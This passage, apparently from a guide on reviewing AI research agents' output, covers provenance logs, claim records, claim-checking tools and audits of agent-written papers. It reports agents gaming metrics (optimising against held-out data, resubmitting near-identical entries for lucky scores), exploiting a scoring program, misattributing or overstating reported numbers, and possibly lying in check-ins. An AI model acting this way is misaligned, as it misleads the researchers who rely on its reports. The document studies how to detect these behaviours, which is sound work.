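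A protected score file shortens the review, because the reviewer can take the file as correct and look for errors only in what the agent wrote about it. It wouldn't have prevented the mistake about variant B, since 74.6 is a real score and would be in that file.

### Keeping the dead ends

A finished paper usually presents only the route that worked. To estimate how much effort goes into failed attempts, *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,008 runs by agents built on 21 models, all on machine-learning tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. Failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent and 59.2% of the tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

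The 90.2% doesn't show how much of a project a typical paper leaves out, because the runs were separate attempts at the same few tasks, whereas a dead end in a research project is one branch of a single effort. The two percentages also imply that a token in a failed run cost about six times as much as one in a successful run, so the cost figure partly reflects which models or types of token were expensive. Still, most of the spending went on work that a write-up of the successful runs would leave out. In the variant B project, such a write-up would omit 11 of the 12 variants.

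Liu and colleagues propose the Agent-Native Research Artifact, a set of linked folders that would replace the paper as the main product of research. It has separate layers for the scientific argument (including files of claims), the code, the raw results and the history of the project. The history is a graph with five types of node: questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and pivots. Each type has its own required content. For example, a decision lists the alternatives and the evidence, a dead end gives the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson, and a pivot gives the reason for the change of direction. Each node is nested under the one that led to it, and an extra field links it to any others it depends on.

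For the invented project, part of the graph might look like this.

| Node | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a change to the method beat the baseline? | Person |
| Dead end | Variant F: expected faster learning, but training became unstable; a lower learning rate did not help | AI executed |
| Pivot | Three changes of this type failed, so try changes to the data order | AI suggested |
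| Experiment | Variant B: five seeds, mean 72.8 | AI executed |
| Decision | Choose B by test accuracy; the alternative was validation accuracy | AI suggested |

The decision at the bottom would tell a reviewer at once that the agent had used the test scores to choose the winner.

People rarely keep records like this by hand, so Liu and colleagues leave the job to the Live Research Manager, a set of instructions that any coding agent can load. It stays silent during the work. At the end of each session, it goes through the conversation, tool outputs, results and code changes and picks out the events that matter to the research. It then assigns each one a type and writes it to the right layer. Observations that don't yet fit any type go into a holding area and become formal entries only when there are signs that the matter is settled, such as a finished experiment or the researcher's explicit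 agreement.

Each event also carries a tag for its origin: the user, an AI suggestion, an action the AI executed, or a user's revision. An AI suggestion keeps that tag until the researcher explicitly confirms it. This prevents an agent's passing idea from being treated as a team decision in later sessions. When an agent carries out a project alone, nearly every tag will name the AI, so the tags are mainly useful for finding the few points where a person stepped in.

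The graph is easy to read, but a language model writes it from a conversation, so it counts as an inferred record. Waiting until the end of an all-night session to write the graph is also risky, because compaction may have removed the details by then. Each node should therefore link to the raw log. When Liu and colleagues built histories from existing RE-Bench runs, they similarly marked each node with the run it came from.

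In a test of how well AI agents could use these histories, agents with the artifact scored 81.4% on 35 questions about what had failed and why, while agents with a conventional write-up and code scored 15.7%. The write-up contained almost none of the answers, so the result mainly shows that agents can find this information when it is recorded.

A second test asked agents to improve on existing solutions to five tasks. On every task, the agent with the history made a useful first move sooner. One started writing a library of ready-made code after 9 minutes, while its counterpart took 395 minutes to reach the same idea. On another task, the agent without the history tried an approach at minute 19, gave it up, and tried it again at minute 350, having forgotten the first failure. But the agents with the history finished behind their counterparts on two of the five tasks, because they kept to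 the recorded strategies while the others found better ones. All the readers in these tests were AIs, so the results don't show whether the graph speeds up human review.

### Claim-aware event traces

The manager writes up a session after it ends. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose recording events as they happen and including the report's statements in the same record. They argue that ordinary logging tools are organised around calls to models and programs, while a reviewer wants to know about results and claims. Two teams can log every call and still have no common way to list a paper's unsupported claims.

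Their trace is an append-only list of events. Each item that a reviewer might inspect, such as a dataset, script, draft or claim, has an identifier and either a hash of its content or a reference to it. An "operator" event records how one item led to another, and a "fitness record" holds an evaluator's verdict on an item and the evaluator's version. Other events record human instructions and decisions to keep or discard a candidate. The trace for the sentence about variant B could look like this.

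| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| New item: results | B's five test scores |
| New item: draft | Text of the report |
| Operator: extract | Copies the sentence from the draft into a separate claim |
| New item: claim | "74.6%, averaged over five seeds", with a link to B's five scores |
| Operator: verify | A checking program compares the claim with the scores |
| Fitness record | Unsupported: the claim gives 74.6, the scores average 72.8 |

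If the agent then corrects the report, the trace keeps the old claim and its failed check alongside the new claim. A reviewer could search for every claim that has failed a check and find the old one without reading the rest of the log.

The check depends on which evidence the claim is linked to. If the agent had linked the sentence to seed 3 alone, a simple checker would have found 74.6 there and passed the sentence.

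Yin and colleagues also list rules that a program can enforce. Every reference must lead to an earlier event or to a declared outside source. Every claim in the final report needs evidence, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label. They also suggest a practical test of whether a system can trace a number in the manuscript to its source. If it can't, it isn't yet good enough for scientific review, even if it logs everything.

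The log also needs protection from later tampering. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of such safeguards in the descriptions of the systems they surveyed, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the log. Yin and colleagues suggest signatures and hash chains. In a hash chain, each event includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old event breaks every later link. Someone with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the harness should regularly send the latest hash to a place the agent can't alter.

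The design is still a proposal, and Yin and colleagues haven't measured whether it helps reviewers. They say it will be useful only if it reduces reviewers' work, and suggest timing how long reviewers take to find unsupported claims with and without a trace. They also leave open how much detail to record, since giving every temporary file its own entry would produce another log that nobody reads.

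### Reading a long run

Arcadia Impact described three of its automated research projects in August 2026. A typical run used four to six Claude agents, working in parallel for about 16 hours. The agents submitted a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and a leaderboard ranked the findings by a score on held-out data.

In one project, agents had to teach a language model some artificial concepts. The best score climbed steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well, but a closer look showed that one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor's, and another had given up on the public metric and was optimising directly against the held-out one. A third had decided that the held-out metric was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical configurations, hoping for a lucky score. In a run record, each of those submissions would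 look like an ordinary experiment, and a reader would notice the problem only by reading them in sequence.

The researcher made the opposite mistake with another project. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and an AI judge scored the text. Most of them resubmitted almost the same post until the judge happened to give it a higher score. The researcher dismissed a whole repeat of this run, and so missed an agent that had restarted with a fresh context and begun collecting and analysing new data.

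In a third project, the agents did well, but the titles of their findings became strings of labels that they had coined for their own settings, so the team found it hard to confirm that the work was as sensible as it seemed. It would help if the harness required agents to update a glossary whenever they coined a label, and if titles gave the change and the result in ordinary words.

The team tried judging runs by their scores, by surveying researchers and by analysing transcripts in detail. It now relies most on what it calls a check-in. The software copies an agent's conversation partway through the run and asks the copy what it is working on. A judge model then scores, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's stated goal and its behaviour match what the researcher wanted. The researcher can start reading where this score drops suddenly, and a rise can be a sign of good work in a run that seemed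 worthless.

An agent can lie in a check-in, as the team acknowledges, and even an honest answer is only the agent's own account. A low score is therefore a reason to read the findings from that hour, but a high score shouldn't be taken to mean that they are sound. The team chose its three cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often check-ins miss something.

### What to keep and what to summarise

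The harness should keep the raw log, the individual scores and the record of every run, including failed ones, because storing these files takes far fewer resources than producing them. Trained models take up much more space, so a team can delete most of them if it keeps their hashes and a note of the deletion. Yin and colleagues apply the same rule to confidential material. A team may remove the content if it keeps the entry, because otherwise a reader can't tell private evidence from missing evidence.

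Summaries are most useful for the agent's conversation, routine progress messages and repeated failures with the same cause. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns a raw trace into a report organised around the goal, its requirements, and what the agent did and observed. The pipeline relies on the trace containing enough information to reconstruct what happened, so it can't make up for poor logging.

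An AI-written summary can mislead even if every word in it is true. One example is "Tested 12 variants and selected B, which reached 74.6%." B reached 74.6% on one seed, but most readers will take the figure for its average. They also can't tell from the sentence that the agent selected B by its test scores. A summary can also repeat a mistake in its source, such as the "41/41" that Claude Fable 5's completion checker reported.

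The reader's question can also distort the answer. Arcadia Impact's team suspects that a researcher who already has a view of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what that view predicts. It is better to ask for events that count against the report's conclusion, and to ask a model that hasn't seen the agent's own summary. For a similar reason, the AI reviewers in Du and colleagues' system take their evidence directly from the stored experiments.

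Each sentence of a summary should include the identifiers of the events behind it, so that a reviewer with ten minutes can open the few that the conclusion depends on. A program, not a language model, should compute the counts in the summary. If every variant had five seeds, the summary of the invented project would begin with a line such as "12 variants, 60 runs finished, 60 scored on test data before the choice of B". A reviewer can read that line in a few seconds and see from the last part that B's lead still needs an independent test.

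## Tying each claim to its evidence

A reviewer can use an event identifier to find the part of the log that relates to a sentence, but still has to work out what the sentence means and whether that part of the log supports it. The agent can do much of this work in advance by writing a claim record, a structured entry that gives the scope of one statement in the report, the evidence for it and a way to test it.

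The agent first has to split its sentences, because one sentence often makes several claims. In the invented example, "74.6% against 71.2%, averaged over five seeds" makes four:

- Variant B's mean accuracy over five seeds is 74.6%.
- The baseline's mean accuracy over five seeds is 71.2%.
- The agent trained and tested both in the same way.
- B is more accurate than the baseline.

The first claim is false and the second is true, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would mislead readers. The last two claims are only implied, but anyone who acts on the result relies on them. The agent can stop splitting the sentence once each claim could be false while the others remain true.

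### What goes into a claim record

In the Agent-Native Research Artifact that Liu and colleagues propose, each entry in the claims file contains a statement, its conditions, the findings that would disprove it, its status and a pointer to the experiment behind it. The experiment's entry points to the raw results. For quick review, the record also needs the computation that turns those results into the reported number. This is the record for the first claim about B.

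| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Variant B's mean test accuracy is 74.6% |
| Conditions | Five seeds, full test set |
| What would disprove it | A mean that does not round to 74.6 |
| Evidence | B's test scores for seeds 1 to 5: 73.1, 71.8, 74.6, 72.4, 72.1 |
| Computation | Mean |
| Recomputed value | 72.8 |
| Status | Refuted |

The agent should fill the evidence field with references to five entries in the protected score file and let a program fetch the values. The program calculates a mean of 72.8 and marks the claim as refuted. A reviewer who distrusts the program can repeat the calculation on a calculator in under a minute.

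Because the record specifies a mean, the claim does not pass just because one of the five scores is 74.6. The conditions also let a program detect a record that lists only seed 3, by counting the entries and finding four seeds missing.

An agent can easily fill the field for what would disprove the claim with something useless, such as "the claim is false if B is not better". Liu and colleagues ask for criteria that a reader can act on, that match the claim's scope, and that an outsider can test without private data. For the claim that B is more accurate, the agent can copy the criterion from its preregistered plan.

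A claim's status should come from a check rather than the agent's confidence, and it can change. *ClaimGarden* describes a system for molecular biology, where new database releases can make an old claim too broad or wrong. The system rechecks claims when their evidence changes and records who or what judged each claim, from which evidence and under which policy. In a machine-learning project, a rerun or a correction would more often trigger the recheck. If the record for the 3.4-point gain lists B's mean as a dependency, a program can flag the gain as soon as the mean fails its check.

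### What counts as evidence

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, distinguish four types of claim. The examples in the table come from the invented project.

| Type | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Earlier work found that data order affects accuracy" | The cited work exists, and its content fits the description |
| Numerical | "B's mean accuracy is 72.8%" | Recorded outputs that give this value |
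| Method | "B differs from the baseline only in data order" | The code that implements the method |
| Conclusion | "B is more accurate than the baseline" | Other supported claims, and reasoning that a reader can check |

A program can check whether a cited paper exists, but a reader or a language model has to decide whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. For a method claim, the record should point to the stored code and the run's configuration, not to the agent's notes.

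Conclusions are the hardest claims to check because different kinds of conclusion need different evidence. Liu and colleagues' rules require a baseline comparison for a claim of improvement, varied test conditions for a claim of generality, and an ablation, which removes one component to measure its effect, for a claim about causes. The variant B project has only a baseline comparison, so it would need an ablation to support "B is more accurate because of its data order" and more datasets to support "B is the better method in general."

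Meng and colleagues leave out qualitative observations and theoretical properties, which are harder to check automatically. A report can still record such claims with the status "needs judgement", so that the reviewer knows where to spend time.

### Linking while writing and linking afterwards

An agent that writes a claim record along with the sentence has the plan, the metric and the result files in front of it, whereas anyone who adds the links later has to infer which file the agent meant. Rasheed and colleagues argue that later checking can't recover unrecorded reasoning and comes too late to stop one error from leading to others.

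Links added after the work is finished are sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues' compiler is a set of instructions that a coding agent follows to turn a finished paper and its code into an artifact with claims and links. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) tested claims from 33 artifacts compiled from finished work. Eight claims contradicted their evidence, and in four of those cases the artifact was at fault, not the original work. The compiler had swapped the headings for average and final accuracy in one table and had turned two hedged claims into strict ones. In the fourth case, the claim was the artifact's own analysis and didn't come from the paper.

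The study had no links made during writing to compare, so it doesn't give an error rate for them. Those links can also be wrong. An agent that mistakes 74.6 for the mean will still link it to B's results. Linking during writing records what the agent relied on, but something other than the agent still has to check the link.

### Chain-of-Evidence

Chain-of-Evidence is a standard for verifiable research that Meng and colleagues developed at Google. Their research agent, ScientistOne, is designed to meet the standard as it works. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's announcement of the system, divides the standard into completeness, which means that every claim has a recorded chain of evidence, and correctness, which means that each chain supports its claim. A report can be complete but incorrect, for example if every sentence has a link but the link for B's mean leads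 to seed 3.

ScientistOne first collects its references from a scholarly database, then runs the experiments. It writes the paper in five steps.

1. **Conceive.** A language model reads the experiment log, scores, code and literature notes and drafts an outline. Every factual claim in the outline has an inline tag pointing to a specific item, such as a line of the log, a score file, a citation or an ablation result.
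2. **Ground.** A program checks that each tagged item exists and that the reported score matches the best run. It labels each claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported.
3. **Critic.** The model looks for problems that need some reading, such as contradictions, overclaims and unfair baselines.
4. **Resolve.** The model rewrites the outline to deal with the problems from the two previous steps. It can go through this cycle twice, and if too few claims have support at the end, the system abandons the paper.
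5. **Compose.** The model writes the paper one section at a time and tags each sentence that contains a number or a citation.

The draft may still go beyond the outline, since paraphrasing can easily make a careful statement stronger. A claim verifier checks the draft again, with different rules for different types of claims. It compares numbers with the tagged evidence, allowing for differences in units. For citations, it uses a language model to judge whether the cited work's abstract supports the sentence. For method claims, it looks for overlapping text in the experiment log. It has no rule for conclusions, and Meng and colleagues list checking them as an open problem.

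When a claim goes further than its source, Meng and Pfister say, the model restates it conservatively. It deletes claims that have no support at all. In rejected papers, Meng and colleagues found overclaims such as "sub-millisecond latency" where the results table gave 7.9 milliseconds. For variant B, a conservative rewrite would change "B is the better method" to "B's mean accuracy was 1.6 points higher over five seeds on this dataset".

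ScientistOne removes the inline tags from the finished paper. That suits a conference submission, but a report for quick review should keep them, perhaps as small links after each claim. Otherwise the reviewer has to search for the evidence again.

Across 15 papers, the verifier found matching evidence for 627 of 639 numbers, or 98.1%. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the program that extracts numbers, such as reading "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. But the verifier accepts any number within 5% of its source. The false claim about B, 74.6, is 2.5% above the correct mean of 72.8, so it would have passed even with a link to that mean. The verifier also searches three lines on either side of the tagged one, where it could find the score for seed 3. Matching this loose isn't adequate for comparing methods that differ by a point or two, though it may be reasonable when a paper rounds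 its numbers.

### The audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues also designed an audit that works on any system's output, whether or not it has evidence tags. They applied it to 75 papers, three from each of five systems on each of five computer-systems problems. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit has four parts:

- rerun the submitted code and compare the score with the one in the paper
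- look for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program
- look up each reference in scholarly databases
- have language models compare the described method with the code

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because the score on one problem depends on the hardware.

| System | Scores confirmed | Papers with rule violations | References not found | Method matches code |
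|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Four of AI Scientist v2's seven score failures were misattributed numbers. In one, the chosen solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation of a different version. The model that wrote the paper had received results from every stage of the project and used one from the wrong stage.

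One AutoResearchClaw paper shows why linking only the reported number to its evidence isn't enough. The paper reported a score of 3,311, within about 3% of the code's average of 3,214. But the code had neither the fast approximate cost model nor the compact encoding of conflicts between transactions that the paper described as parts of its algorithm.

The researchers who designed the audit also built the winning system and adapted the other four to the tasks, and they acknowledge that the adaptation affected the results. They advise leaving AI Scientist v2 out of comparisons of rule violations and methods because its built-in instructions suited a different kind of task. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed when the auditors ran them because helper files were missing, so some of its failures came from packaging, not false reporting.

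People checked the failures that the first three parts flagged, but nobody systematically looked for failures that the audit had missed. The audit missed at least one in ScientistOne's own work, a solution to a database problem that rearranges columns in a way that raises the score without solving the task properly. Only one of the five AI judges flagged it, and the audit requires a majority, so the table lists no violations for ScientistOne. Meng and colleagues disclose this themselves.

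ScientistOne's one method mismatch was in a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The verifier may have missed this because it checks method claims against the log, not the code. Meng and Pfister's announcement, which is itself about tying claims to evidence, attributes the finding to the wrong system by giving the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems did.

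The audit is good evidence that agents' papers often fail these checks, but weaker evidence that evidence chains account for ScientistOne's lead. AI Scientist v2 also had no invented references, since it too takes them from a database, and DeepScientist had 11 of 12 scores confirmed without keeping evidence chains. The audit compares whole systems, so it can't separate the effect of the tags from the effects of the systems' other differences.

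### Turning a claim into a test

ARATest, the program that He and colleagues used on the 33 artifacts, replaces loose matching with an exact test for each claim. The agent adds a declaration to the claim record but doesn't write the test code. It chooses from a fixed list of claim patterns, such as "A exceeds B on every named dataset" or "this ratio equals the stated value", and fills in the details.

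The declaration must specify which cases count, which quantities to compare and what relation must hold between them. One paper in the study claims that a measure called LCA distance predicts models' accuracy on unfamiliar images better than their ordinary accuracy does, on four named datasets. The results support this on all four but show the opposite on a fifth, which the claim explicitly excludes. A test over the whole table would therefore wrongly reject the claim, whereas ARATest confirms it and reports the fifth dataset as a known boundary.

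The declaration also has to specify the same quantity as the claim. The claim here is about averages, so the test has to compare averages. A test that required every run of B to beat every run of the baseline would fail, because B's worst seed scored 71.8 and the baseline's best scored 71.9. He and colleagues found a similar case when they reran the code for a statistical method. One seed gave a rate of 0.235, outside the accepted range of 0.13 to 0.23, but the claim was about the mean over seeds, which was within the range at 0.2075.

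For B's mean, the declaration would require the average of the five scores to round to 74.6, meaning it falls between 74.55 and 74.65. The actual average is 72.8, so the test returns "violated". It also returns the five scores, so a reader can repeat the calculation without the rest of the project. The test can also return "holds" or "inconclusive".

He and colleagues had an agent try to write declarations for all 243 claims in the artifacts.

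| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Held | 32 |
| Violated | 8 |
| Inconclusive | 14 |
| No faithful declaration with all its evidence | 189 |

Two of the violations were numerical errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed both. One paper reports that its method trains 8.4 times faster than a competitor, but the training times in its table are 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. A careful reader could easily miss this error because finding it requires dividing one time by the other.

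ARATest produced a verdict on only 16.5% of the claims. It may cover a smaller share in new papers, because the researchers had already seen these claims when they designed its patterns. Of the 189 claims it couldn't test, 123 needed another method, such as a proof, and 49 had an unclear meaning. An agent that writes its own claims could avoid some of the unclear ones by stating them precisely.

Half of the inconclusive verdicts were due to rounding. Subtracting 57.3 from 79.1 gives a gain of 21.8 points, but each score could be off by up to 0.05, so the gain could be off by up to 0.1. A reader therefore can't confirm the last digit from the table. A claim record can avoid this without extra work by pointing to the unrounded scores.

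To test detection, the researchers planted 553 errors in the result tables of two papers. ARATest found all of them, while a language model with the same evidence found 342 and the same model with a calculator found 319. None of the three raised a false alarm on the 19 valid cases. Strict scoring accounts for part of the gap. In 127 of its 211 misses, the model without the calculator correctly rejected the claim but cited a different error from the planted one. It reached the right overall verdict in 458 of 504 cases, compared with all 504 for ARATest. The model with the calculator often ran into a limit on input length, so its result is weak evidence about whether calculators help.

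These results assume that the declarations are correct. A model wrote them and another AI reviewed them, and the only people who confirmed any finding were the researchers who wrote the two papers with errors. An agent could also write a declaration that leaves out the difficult cases. The reviewer should therefore read each main claim's declaration, which is much shorter than the code and logs behind the claim.

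The tolerance also affects how many errors a check finds. He and colleagues tried several tolerances on 24 altered tables. ARATest found every error when it allowed a difference of half a unit in the last printed digit, but only six when it allowed two units. An exact test is practical when the record specifies the right entries, but matching a report's numbers to files without such links is harder.

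### Repairing a claim that fails

A claim may fail because of an error earlier in the research. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a graph linking the research problem, a gap in earlier work, a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. When an inspection finds a broken link, the agent goes back to the earliest faulty item and redoes everything that depends on it. If the repair makes matters worse, the agent restores an earlier version. It writes the paper only when every claim it has kept has a valid chain of links.

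In one EviGraph run, the hypothesis was about a model's attention patterns, but the research gap meant to motivate it was about overcomplicated classifiers. An ordinary pipeline would have continued because the experiment had run without errors. EviGraph redid the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim. This makes the final argument more coherent, but it also lets the agent change its hypothesis after seeing results. The report should list such a repair as a deviation from the plan, or readers will think the new hypothesis was a prediction made before the experiment.

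The researchers extracted the claims from finished papers and checked how many they could trace to evidence from the run. They could trace 37.85% of claims for EviGraph, 27% for AutoResearchClaw and 14.4% for NanoResearch, another research agent. Agreement between reported values and execution records was highest for NanoResearch at 96.15%, compared with 87.73% for EviGraph and 53% for AutoResearchClaw. A system can therefore report numbers accurately and still make many claims that its experiments don't support.

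EviGraph requires evidence for every claim, yet it ends up with support for fewer than four in ten. Ren and colleagues explain that the extraction step also picks up broad and implicit claims that are hard to trace. Some of these probably enter when the model turns the graph into prose, so a report's claims should be extracted again from the final text. The study didn't test EviGraph with individual components removed, so it doesn't show how much the graph itself contributed.

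### Measuring how well a report supports checking

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for comparing reports. They illustrate three of them with a made-up report on whether giving a language model retrieved documents makes its answers more accurate. The report draws on four sources and makes three claims.

| Measure | Definition | Made-up report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to their sources ÷ all claims | 1 of 3 |
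| Provenance soundness | Claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim ÷ all such pairs | 1 of 4 |
| Contradiction transparency | Contradictions reported ÷ contradictions present in the sources | 0 of 2 |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, over a sample of claims | Not given |

Coverage and soundness correspond roughly to Google's completeness and correctness. Suppose the agent links each of the four claims about variant B to one source, and only the link from B's mean to seed 3 is bad. Coverage is 100% but soundness is 75%, so a team that tracked only coverage would miss the bad link.

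Computing soundness requires a score for how strongly each source supports its claim and a threshold for counting the claim as supported. If the claim reports a mean, recomputing the mean can settle whether the source supports it, but for a citation or a conclusion the score will usually come from a language model. Coverage depends on how finely the text is split into claims, so the coverage of two reports is comparable only if both are split by the same method.

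Contradiction transparency is the hardest to measure, because the denominator includes contradictions the agent never noticed. It is still worth attempting in an experiment report. If B had the best test accuracy but another variant had the best validation accuracy, the record for the claim that B is best should include both results.

Audit effort is the measure closest to what a reviewer cares about, but measuring it requires timing people. Rasheed and colleagues suggest an easier substitute, counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. This count would make the false claim about variant B's mean look easier to check than the correct one, because the false claim's path goes through a single run, while the correct path goes through five runs and an average.

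## Checking automatically that numbers come from the right result

A reviewer needs another way to find a number's source when the agent hasn't written claim records or has linked a claim to the wrong result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for the source using only the paper and the files the agent left. They tested it against people's judgements on submissions to *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of 15 open research problems described earlier.

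### What the unsupported numbers turned out to be

One researcher labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, and a second independently labelled 48 of them. For each number, they saw the sentence or table cell containing it and the three closest entries in the agent's result files, but not the program's verdict. They could also open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
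| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 211 numbers that reported a result, 53 had no support, and 47 of those 53 were real values from the wrong source. That is 89%, or 81% after weighting to correct for the extra numbers deliberately included in the sample because the program had accepted them. The agent didn't necessarily invent the six values with no source. Some were quotations from earlier papers, and it may have calculated others while writing and never saved them.

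The same kinds of mix-up kept recurring.

| Pattern | What the paper reports | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | The standard deviation of a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean relative error over three seeds | One seed's error, or the absolute error |
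| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control using raw input | A version using a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 for quantum gates | A log line giving 1.57 seconds for one step |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value in a training configuration |

The labels look fairly reliable. The two researchers agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both judged, but only after the first revised four labels that broke the written rules. The second had already chosen the revised label in all four cases. The first researcher also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original answers. Fifteen labels stayed the same and the other five all moved towards "wrong source", so the true number of misattributions may be slightly above 47.

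### Checks that need only the paper

Psychologists were checking reported numbers by computer long before research agents existed. A psychology paper usually gives a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a program called statcheck extracts all three, recalculates the p-value and flags any mismatch.

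The program statcheck allows for rounding. Suppose a paper reports a t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and p < .05. The recalculated p-value is .055, which looks like an error, but statcheck accepts the result because the 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, for which p is .0498. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that may have changed whether a result counted as significant.

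statcheck can read only results in a standard format. In a comparison with manual extraction it found 67.5% of them, and many of those it missed were in tables. It still seems to be useful. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two journals that adopted it with two that didn't, and inconsistencies fell considerably faster at the adopters. Nobody assigned the journals at random, so other changes at those journals may have contributed.

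*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a check for whether a reported mean is arithmetically possible. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, the total must be a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and the next possible total, 146, gives 5.21, so a paper that reports 5.19 must contain a mistake. Of the 71 papers Brown and Heathers could test, 36 seemed to have at least one impossible mean. The same arithmetic works for accuracy on a small test set. With 250 examples, no single run can score 74.6%, because 186 correct answers give 74.4% and 187 give 74.8%.

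These tests are easy to run and need no access to the agent's files, but they check only whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other. A number taken from the wrong result is usually still a possible value. For example, Variant B scored 74.6 on one seed, but five seeds could also average 74.6, so GRIM would accept it as the average.

### Why finding the value isn't enough

Searching the agent's files for a reported value catches few unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this check accepts 87% to 95% of them, depending on the sample. An agent's working folder can hold thousands of values, and a number with two or three digits will often match one by accident. The search also can't catch a number attributed to the wrong result, because that number is in the files.

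The search accepted 208 of the 211 results. About three quarters of those were traceable, roughly the same share as in the whole sample, so a match was almost no help in judging whether a result was traceable.

### How the checker works

The checker starts with the paper's LaTeX source, the text file that typesetting software turns into the finished paper. It extracts every number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. For numbers in prose, it also extracts the surrounding 160 characters, and for numbers in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It ignores whole numbers because most are counts or years, so it can't catch a wrong count of seeds or training epochs.

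The checker collects values as evidence from logs and other result files that programs wrote. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number the agent typed may not have come from an experiment. It labels each value with its file path and its position in the file, such as a column heading. It also sets aside bulk data such as long arrays, since a paper's summary numbers rarely come from there.

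It then takes each number through three steps.

1. **Match the value.** An entry matches if it rounds to the reported number at the reported precision. For 74.6%, that means any entry between 74.55 and 74.65, or the same value written as a fraction, such as 0.746.
2. **Compare the words.** Let C be the set of words around the number in the paper, without filler words, and E the set of words in the entry's label. The entry's score is

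   s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

   where |C ∩ E| is the number of words that the two sets share and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in both together. The score runs from 0, for no shared words, to 1, for identical sets. Dividing by √|C ∪ E| lowers the score of long labels that have a few words in common with almost any sentence. The checker keeps the best score among the matching entries.
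3. **Try decoys.** The checker repeats the first two steps with up to ten false values close to the real one, moving the last digit by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in each direction. It then computes

   p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys)

   If a false value does as well as the reported one, the match could easily be a coincidence.

The verdict is "certified" if the score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the reported value must score higher than all of them, because a single tie raises p to 2/11, or 0.18. If the value occurs in the files but fails either test, the verdict is "unattributed". If it doesn't occur outside the bulk data, the verdict is "untraced".

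One paper in the study reports a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match is an entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper reports 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match is a training setting that scores 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. The human label was "wrong source".

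### How far a reader can trust the verdicts

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before they labelled any numbers, so they couldn't have tuned them to fit the labels. On submissions they had set aside until the end, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

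The next table shows the effect of adding the checker's parts one at a time. For the last column, the researchers used a false value that the decoy test never uses.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | False values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 87.4% |
| Ignore bulk data | 206 | 158 | 71.7% |
| Also require a word score of 0.12 | 103 | 95 | 18.9% |
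| Also require the decoy test | 85 | 78 | 1.3% |

Comparing the words removes most of the misattributed numbers. The decoy test doesn't improve precision further on the labelled sample, and it rejects 17 traceable numbers. It is meant to catch numbers that no experiment produced but that happen to match something with a plausible label. Such numbers were rare in the sample, but a reviewer would very much want to catch one.

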